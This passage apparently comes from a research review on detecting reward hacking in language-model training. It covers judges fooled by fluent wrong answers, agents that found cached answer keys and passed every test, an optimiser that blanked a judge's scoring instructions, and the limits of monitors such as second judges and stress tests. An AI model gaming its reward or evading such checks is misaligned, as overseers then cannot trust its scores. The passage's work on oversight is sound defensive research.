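| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Fooled fraction | Judge's acceptance | Accuracy |
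|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
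| Llama, 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama, 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo, 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | Not recorded | 61% → 47% |

In the most extreme case, the smallest OLMo judge accepted practically all of the final answers, of which only 2% were correct.

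The rise in acceptance was misleading as a measure of progress, but the final acceptance rate indicated how much accuracy a policy had lost. Spearman's rho between the two, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.91 over the 11 pairings, and the policies with the highest acceptance rates lost the most accuracy.

The formula for the acceptance rate implies that acceptance can't rise by more percentage points than accuracy unless the judge's error rates change. Neither policy gained more than 5.4 points of greedy accuracy, even with the answer key as the reward. Acceptance rose by at least 11 points in every pairing where Wang recorded it, so the judge's error rates must have changed. Some of that change could be harmless, because a judge that rejects fewer correct answers also accepts more. A developer without an answer key wouldn't have known how little the policies could improve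 in 150 steps.

In 220 wrong answers checked by hand in Wang's study, the most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). Almost all were fluent solutions without any obvious trick, so the errors are visible only to a reader who checks the reasoning, unlike the impersonations in the runs by Kenton and colleagues. Answer length was also misleading. The policies' answers grew longer in most pairings, but in every pairing where the judge was at least as large as the policy, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't.

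### When the measurement of truth goes wrong

Scoring against an answer key can also mismeasure accuracy. Wang at first counted an answer as correct only if its last line had the prescribed format. During training, some policies stopped using that format, so the program marked their correct answers as wrong. In two runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, greedy accuracy under this rule was 1% and 6% at step 150, although the policies' true accuracy had not fallen.

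Wang then switched to a more lenient rule that takes the last number in the answer if the prescribed line is missing. This rule also makes errors. One solution had the correct answer, that Bob can shuck 240 oysters in 2 hours, but the rule took the 2. Of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the rule had marked wrong, 17 were correct, including 12 from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Correcting for such errors lowers that pairing's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. Any measure that compares the judge with an automatic answer key can show a false divergence in this way.

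### More accurate samples without better answers

The accuracy of the answers sampled during training gave a more optimistic picture than greedy accuracy. It rose almost as much with the best judge as with the answer key.

| Source of reward | Policy | Sampled accuracy, steps 1–10 | Highest sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 0.5B | 23% | 47% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 23% | 47% |
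| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 1.5B | 50% | 72% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 52% | 75% |

Most of the early rise came from sharpening, Wang's term for the concentration on greedy answers described earlier. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. Its greedy answer is correct, but only 40% of its samples are. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.8, the share of correct samples doubles and the greedy answer stays the same.

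To measure this, Wang took policies from step 50, sampled four answers to each held-out problem and compared them with the greedy answers. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy had risen by 13 percentage points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. Greedy accuracy had changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, and both margins of error included zero. Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from problems that the policies already solved greedily. On those problems, the share of correct samples rose from 33% to 67% for the smaller policy and from 49% to 79% for the larger one.

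The policies trained on the answer key had also become sharper by step 50, so sharpening is not a sign of exploitation, but it does affect whether an alarm is timely. In 33 of the 42 runs with a judge, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before sampled accuracy peaked. Stopping at that point would often be too early if a developer plans to use single random samples from the policy. If the policy will answer greedily, stopping then would lose almost no accuracy, because greedy accuracy hardly improved at any stage.

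Wang did not record entropy throughout training. The closest measurement is the average negative log-probability per token of the policy's own samples, which estimates token entropy. It had fallen by step 50 in all four pairings where Wang initially checked it. Without measurements throughout training, we can't tell whether it fell before or after the judge began accepting more wrong answers.

### Predicting how deeply the judge will be fooled

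Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC on the starting policy's answers. Judges that better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less by the policy later. Across the 12 pairings, Spearman's rho between the AUC and the later fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The table above also gives a correlation of −0.75 between the AUC and lost accuracy. This supports using agreement on the policy's own answers to choose among similar judges.

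Judges with almost the same AUC could have very different fooled fractions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge both had an AUC of about 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. Size was a poor predictor across families, where the fooled fractions of judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

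The AUC was less useful for predicting when exploitation began. Its rank correlation with the logarithm of the onset step was 0.51, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.92.

Wang also tested whether the judge's lead over the policy matters more than its own ability. Kenton and colleagues had argued that reward hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang defined the lead as

logit(AUC of the judge) − logit(accuracy of the policy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

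The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. The smaller policy nevertheless reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner than the larger one, when it should have taken at least as long if the lead determined the pace. A second set of two judge-policy pairings, also chosen in advance, differed in the same direction.

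This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't refute Kenton and colleagues. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and the one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Twelve pairings are also too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's AUC from that of its lead.

Wang also screened eight candidates on eight pairings to find a better predictor than the AUC. The best was the slope of a curve that predicts correctness from the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the AUC. Wang fixed this choice and its predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges.

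The new predictor ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, with an average error of 0.188. The AUC ordered all three correctly, with an average error of 0.095. Wang calls the test inconclusive, because with only three judges a random guess gets the whole order right one time in six. Still, the large advantage from the screening did not carry over to new judges. An alarm chosen because it fits a handful of past runs could fail in the same way.

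### Comparing the three studies

The comparison is more reliable than one based on a gold judge, because the policy may learn to deceive the gold judge as well, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But all three studies examined training that was likely to go wrong, so they are better evidence of whether a measure responds to divergence than of how often it gives a false alarm. The debate runs are a partial exception, since the MCC stayed stable for much longer there. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is another, since the gap between reward and truth stayed flat for all 100 steps and an alarm based on its growth would not have gone off.

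The verdicts in the table apply to each measure as a warning of divergence.

| Study | Measure | Direction | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarr (toy system) | Rank correlation over all strings | Fell | Fastest at the start | Early, but coincided with the only real gain |
| Sarr | Entropy | Fell almost to zero | By round 3 | Too late to mark the end of the gains |
| Sarr | Judge's score | Rose | Throughout | No warning by itself |
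| Kenton and colleagues | MCC | Fell without debate, stable for much longer with it | Steadily during training | Separated the runs that went wrong |
| Kenton and colleagues | Entropy | Not reported | Not reported | None possible |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge's score | Rose with and without debate | Continued after accuracy peaked | No warning by itself |
| Wang | False-positive rate | Rose in all 12 pairings | Onset between steps 13 and 49 | Early, usually before sampled accuracy peaked |
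| Wang | AUC | Reported only before training | Before training | Predicted depth better than timing |
| Wang | Entropy | No curve; an estimate fell in the four pairings first checked | Step 50 only | None possible |
| Wang | Judge's acceptance rate | Rose in all 11 pairings recorded | From the start to step 150 | Final level tracked lost accuracy |

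## Checks when truth labels are scarce

Developers who train on essays or medical advice can't look up or calculate the truth for every answer, as the researchers could in the runs compared above. They can pay people to label a few answers, or they can use a cheaper substitute. A quantity calculated from the judge and the policy alone can reveal that the judge has diverged from the truth only with a further assumption, so each substitute is only as reliable as the assumption it adds.

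### What a labelled sample costs

Labelling a random sample of current answers adds the weakest assumption, which is that the people doing it are right on average. Suppose a developer labels n answers at the start of training and n others at a later checkpoint, to find out whether the correlation between judge and truth has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

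turns a sample correlation r into a number with a variance of about 1/(n − 3). It gives 0.693 for 0.6 and 0.424 for 0.4, a difference of 0.269. To detect the fall 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, this difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.269)² ≈ 220.

Spearman's rho is slightly noisier, and the usual correction for this raises the required number of labels to about 230. Detecting smaller falls in correlation takes far more labels, but a large sample at the start reduces the number needed for every later check.

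| Fall in correlation | Labels per checkpoint, equal samples | Labels per later checkpoint, with 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.2 | 69 | 37 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 220 | 125 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 762 | 616 |

These figures are for a single comparison. A developer who tests ten checkpoints at the 5% level could get at least one false alarm in up to 40% of healthy runs. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.5% level instead raises the number of labels needed from 220 to 370.

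A within-prompt correlation needs more labels, because some of the information in them goes to estimating each prompt's averages. Detecting the same fall takes about 256 labels per checkpoint with eight answers per prompt (32 prompts), and about 438 with two answers per prompt. The correlation can also fall because the answers have become more alike, so the developer should use the same labels to check the judge's error on answers of matched quality.

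If answers are either right or wrong, the number of labels needed depends on how many of the sampled answers are wrong. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 22% to 54%, like the one in Wang's runs, takes about 33 wrong answers per sample, or about 83 labels if 40% of answers are wrong. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 354 wrong answers per sample, or 885 labels.

To find out whether average quality is falling, a developer can combine a few human labels with the judge's own scores. The judge scores a large number of answers, people label a random few of them, and the developer uses the relation between score and label in that sample to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. This multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between score and label. At a correlation of 0.6, 64 labels give the same precision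 as 100 labels without the judge's scores, and at 0.4 it takes 84. A poor judge doesn't bias the estimate much, but as the judge starts to diverge from the truth, the correlation falls and the method saves fewer labels.

### A hidden answer key

Zhou replaced human labels with a "hidden anchor", an answer key for separate questions that the judge never sees and training never uses. In the audited runs, a single 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. On 1,319 GSM8K test questions, averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

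It takes few questions to detect a gap this large. Zhou used only 128 in several experiments, which gives the gap a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 percentage points. The audit also raised no false alarm when the answer key supplied the reward, since the gap changed by less than one point. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gap widened in three of five runs, and the other two showed neither a significantly higher acceptance rate nor more accepted wrong answers.

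The choice of questions matters because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, even if the judge accepts every answer. When Zhou let the policy reason, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points, even though the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. An audit on questions the policy usually gets right will therefore look reassuring unless it also reports the false-positive rate.

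The audit needs answers that a program can match exactly. To audit essays, a developer could mix in some mathematics questions and assume that the policy fools the judge about equally often on both. But a policy that has learned to flatter the reader or add a confident conclusion might do so only in essays, which the answer key doesn't cover.

The answer key also has to stay hidden from the agents being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. Some agents found cached answer keys in their environment and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. Wahi's precautions include planted cases that no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

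Labels lose their value as a check once developers use them for tuning. Suppose a judge agrees with experts half the time. On a test of 15 labelled items, the judge has only a 1.8% chance of agreeing with them on 12 or more. But if a developer tries 50 versions of the judge's prompt that also agree with experts half the time, and their results are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one version will agree on 12 or more.

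In one of Wahi's examples of such tuning, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the change. Checking the correlation with the reference ratings would have exposed the failure, because a constant score doesn't rank anything.

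### A second judge

A stronger judge that gives no training reward can grade the policy periodically. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark.

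The score gap is the training judge's average score minus the second judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the second judge rejects. Suppose the training judge scores 100 equally weighted criteria, accepting 40 that the second judge rejects and rejecting 3 that the second judge accepts. The overclaim fraction is then 40% and the gap is 37 points. In these runs, the training judge rarely rejected criteria that the second judge accepted, so the two measures were almost equal, but the overclaim fraction also shows which criteria the judges disagree on.

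For the largest policy on medical questions, the second judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the second judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut would reliably raise the reward. With this change, the average gap late in training on science questions was 29.5 points instead of 37.2.

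One argument for treating a widening gap between two judges' scores as a sign of hacking is that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can neither create nor remove a growing gap. This holds if the bias is the same for every answer. But a judge's fixed preference for some feature can widen or narrow the gap, because training changes how common that feature is.

Suppose each judge's average score equals the average true quality plus a weight times the share of answers with a bulleted summary, and training raises this share from 20% to 80%.

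| Weight, training judge | Weight, second judge | True quality | Training judge's score | Second judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.41 | 0.06 → 0.24 |

Both judges stay fixed in every row. In the first row, the second judge measures the decline correctly. In the second row, it shares most of the training judge's bias, so its score rises as quality falls. In the third row, it penalizes summaries and gives a false alarm about a policy that is improving. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out a second judge whose errors change with the policy. They add that the late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which makes a false alarm unlikely in their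 runs.

Zhou's data show that the case in the second row is a real danger. He had other judges score the self-trained policy's answers without retraining anything. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the error rates he reports for each judge.

| Who grades the answers | Accepted before training | Accepted after | Gap to the training judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge (Qwen3, 4B) | 72% | 92% | – |
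| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54% | 58% | 18 → 33 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 81% | 93% | −9 → −1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 66% | 85% | 6 → 6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 65% | 80% | 7 → 12 |
| Answer key | 21% | 20% | 51 → 72 |

All four second judges accepted more answers after training, though accuracy hadn't improved. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap between the two judges' scores stayed at 6 points while the gap between those scores and the true accuracy grew by 21 points. Only Llama would have given a clear warning. Because all four second judges' scores rose, an alarm that waits for the second judge's score to fall would not have gone off with any of them.

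These judges are much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may share fewer errors with the policies it graded. But a strong judge can still be misled. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy misled a far larger gold judge. A growing gap is a good reason to collect labels, though a steady gap is only weak evidence that the learned judge still tracks the truth.

The second judge also must not contribute to the reward. When Zhou trained a policy to satisfy judges from three families at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

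### Making the second judge's errors different

For questions with a definite answer, Zhou obtained a more independent second judge by giving the same model different instructions. When told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, the 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, even though it could still see the policy's solution while working.

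This works because a judge that finds its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge has to be able to solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs and compared how often they accepted their pick with how often it passed its tests. Answering first narrowed the gap between the two rates from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

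Open-ended tasks don't have a single answer to commit to, and two different models given the same instructions can share their weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on lists of criteria and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluate it. In the medical run with the stronger of the two training judges, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

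A second judge should therefore differ from the first in its instructions as well as its model. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest a more sensitive measure than the overclaim fraction. They take only the criteria that the training judge has started accepting since the last checkpoint, and calculate the share that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

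### How much disagreement is noise

Two judges can also disagree by chance. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) had a Claude model and an OpenAI model rate a small policy's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Between successive checkpoints, the two average ratings moved in opposite directions 14 times out of 31, close to the half expected if the directions were random and unrelated. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.05 points leaves 5 opposite movements, and ignoring those smaller than 0.1 leaves 1. An alarm based on opposite movements therefore needs a minimum threshold for the size of the changes.

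On individual prompts, the judges' ratings moved in opposite directions in only 75 of 1,920 comparisons, partly because a rating often didn't change. But checking individual prompts did reveal problems in 3 of 12 training settings, where the reward rose while the main judge's rating fell on some prompts. The checkpoint averages never showed this pattern.

Abahana also tried to predict these cases using data from the previous checkpoint, including scores, KL divergence and answer length. The predictor caught 79% of them, but only one alarm in six was correct. Its strongest signal was a high previous rating from the main judge. Regression to the mean may explain part of its success, since an answer whose rating was high by chance tends to score lower at the next checkpoint regardless of what the policy has learned.

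### Stress tests on the answers

Another approach is to change an answer's form and see whether its score survives. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of each answer with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They make five more that keep the layout but paraphrase or condense the content. The test statistic is

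G = (average drop from changing the form) / (sum of the average drops from changing form and content),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. A G above 0.6 counts as gaming. In one of their examples, changing the form lowers the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowers it by 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the answer passes.

This test assumes that the policy exploits the judge through form, and that the altered versions are otherwise as good as the original. The content half of the test is questionable because a good judge would give a faithful paraphrase the same score. Both drops could then be close to zero, making their ratio meaningless. In another of the paper's examples, the two drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a G of 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1.

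| Domain | Human-labelled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, simulated robots and similar environments | 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 answers | 74.2% | 78.6% |

About one in four flags was false in the language-model tests. Another table in the paper gives slightly lower figures for language models, 71.7% and 75.2%. Both sets of figures are for a system that combines the stress test with other detectors, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge and human ratings.

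In runs with ten checkpoints, the paper reports that the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Its detailed example of an early alarm comes from the correlation detector, which flagged a run at checkpoint 4 as the correlation fell from 0.84 towards 0.61. That detector needs fresh human ratings, so the lead time is better evidence that on-policy correlation gives early warning than that a label-saving check does.

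The stress test used alone caught 76% of exploits that depended on format, but only 11–18% of confident falsehoods, sycophantic agreement and invented citations. The correlation detector caught 67–71% of those last three kinds. The fluent wrong solutions in the mathematics runs by Wang and Zhou have no unusual format to remove, so the stress test would probably miss most of them too.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

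Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses no judge at all, called the self-internalization gap. The current policy receives a prompt together with the grading criteria and writes ten answers. The researchers calculate each answer's average log-probability per token under the same policy, once with the criteria in the prompt and once without. The gap is the second number subtracted from the first, with the sign reversed:

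gap = (average without the criteria) − (average with the criteria).

If the averages are −0.80 without the criteria and −0.50 with them, the gap is −0.30. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to give, without seeing the criteria, the answers it would give if it saw them. The idea is that a policy that has started to exploit the judge moves away from those answers again.

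In four runs, two on medical and two on science questions, this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both mostly rise will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With the weaker training judge, both peaked around the middle of training, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The pattern also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, though each setting had only one run.

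This check assumes that the policy writes good answers when it sees the criteria, and that the criteria describe good answers. If a policy wrote the same deceptive answer whether or not it saw the criteria, the gap would be zero. The second assumption failed in the medical run with the stronger training judge, where the gap kept shrinking until the end even though the panel preferred the untrained policy on overall quality.

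### Planting an error to test the alarm

Alarms are hard to evaluate because nobody knows when hacking began in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this by deliberately adding an error to the judge's scores. Its training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. The average scores with and without the bonus then differ by exactly 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature.

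The researchers date the onset to the first step at which this difference and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with four planted features on each of two datasets, and it exploited the feature in six of the eight settings. The onset ranged from step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. Within each dataset, features that correlated with good answers early in training had earlier onsets, presumably because rewarding good answers also made those features more common.

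They then tested detectors that could read the prompts, criteria, answers and combined scores, but not the score without the bonus. The best was a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed and narrows down when it changed. It dated five of the six onsets to within 16 steps. It was 82 steps late in the sixth run, but the feature spread so gradually that different thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six onsets, and giving them the score didn't help.

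All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Any attentive reader would also notice the planted features, but could miss an arithmetic slip in a tidy solution. The scores without the bonus come from an ordinary learned judge that makes its own errors, so even these onsets are dated using a judge's scores rather than the truth.

### A monitoring procedure

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It is inferred from the results above, and its numbers are starting points.

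At every step, the training loop can log the judge's average score and acceptance rate, the spread of scores within groups, entropy, KL divergence, answer length and the share of answers cut off at the length limit. If the judge scores separate criteria, each score should be logged separately. The developer should also store a random sample of answers from regular checkpoints so that people can label them later. If the error rate rises once and stays high, a binary search over the checkpoints will find where the rise began. With 24 stored checkpoints and 125 labels per checkpoint examined, the search takes about 625 labels instead of 3,000.

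Periodically, a second judge with a different model and different instructions grades the same prompts as the first, and people label a random sample of current answers. About 1,000 labels at the start and 125 at each check would be enough to detect a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.4. These labels must not be used to tune either judge. Exploitation began between steps 13 and 49 in Wang's runs and as late as step 478 in CHERRL, so a fixed number of steps between checks is hard to justify. It seems more sensible to check whenever either the KL divergence or the acceptance rate has risen by a set amount.

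| Readings | Possible explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score rises, second judge's score is flat or falls | Exploitation, or a second judge that dislikes the new style | Label more answers now |
| Both judges' scores rise faster than the policy could plausibly improve | Unexpected progress, or errors that both judges share | Bring the next labels forward |
| Labelled false-positive rate rises, labelled accuracy doesn't | Exploitation | Halt, return to the stored policy with the best labelled quality, change the judge |
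| Correlation falls, error at matched quality doesn't | Answers growing alike | Continue |
| Entropy close to zero, labels still good | The policy has settled on good answers | Stop if quality has levelled off, and keep an earlier version |
| A co-trained judge's score rises with entropy close to zero | The judge is changing | Rescore old answers with a saved copy of the judge, then label |

In this scheme, a developer halts a run for good only on the evidence of truth labels, because alarms that don't use labels are wrong too often. If the labels take days to arrive, the developer can pause training in the meantime. An exception is an obvious trick, such as a solution that includes its own favourable review, which is reason enough to halt once someone has read it.

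When an alarm prompts more human labelling, some of the labels need to go to answers chosen at random. Labelling answers that the two judges disagree about is the quickest way to find out which judge is wrong, but it can't reveal errors they share. In Zhou's test, after self-play, three judges from different families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. People who labelled only disagreements would have seen none of these.

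Before the real run, a developer could test the alarms on a trial run in which the judge's scores include a planted bonus like CHERRL's. If the alarms don't go off as the rewarded feature spreads, they need fixing. If they do, the developer knows they catch errors of that kind and can repeat the test with a subtler bonus.
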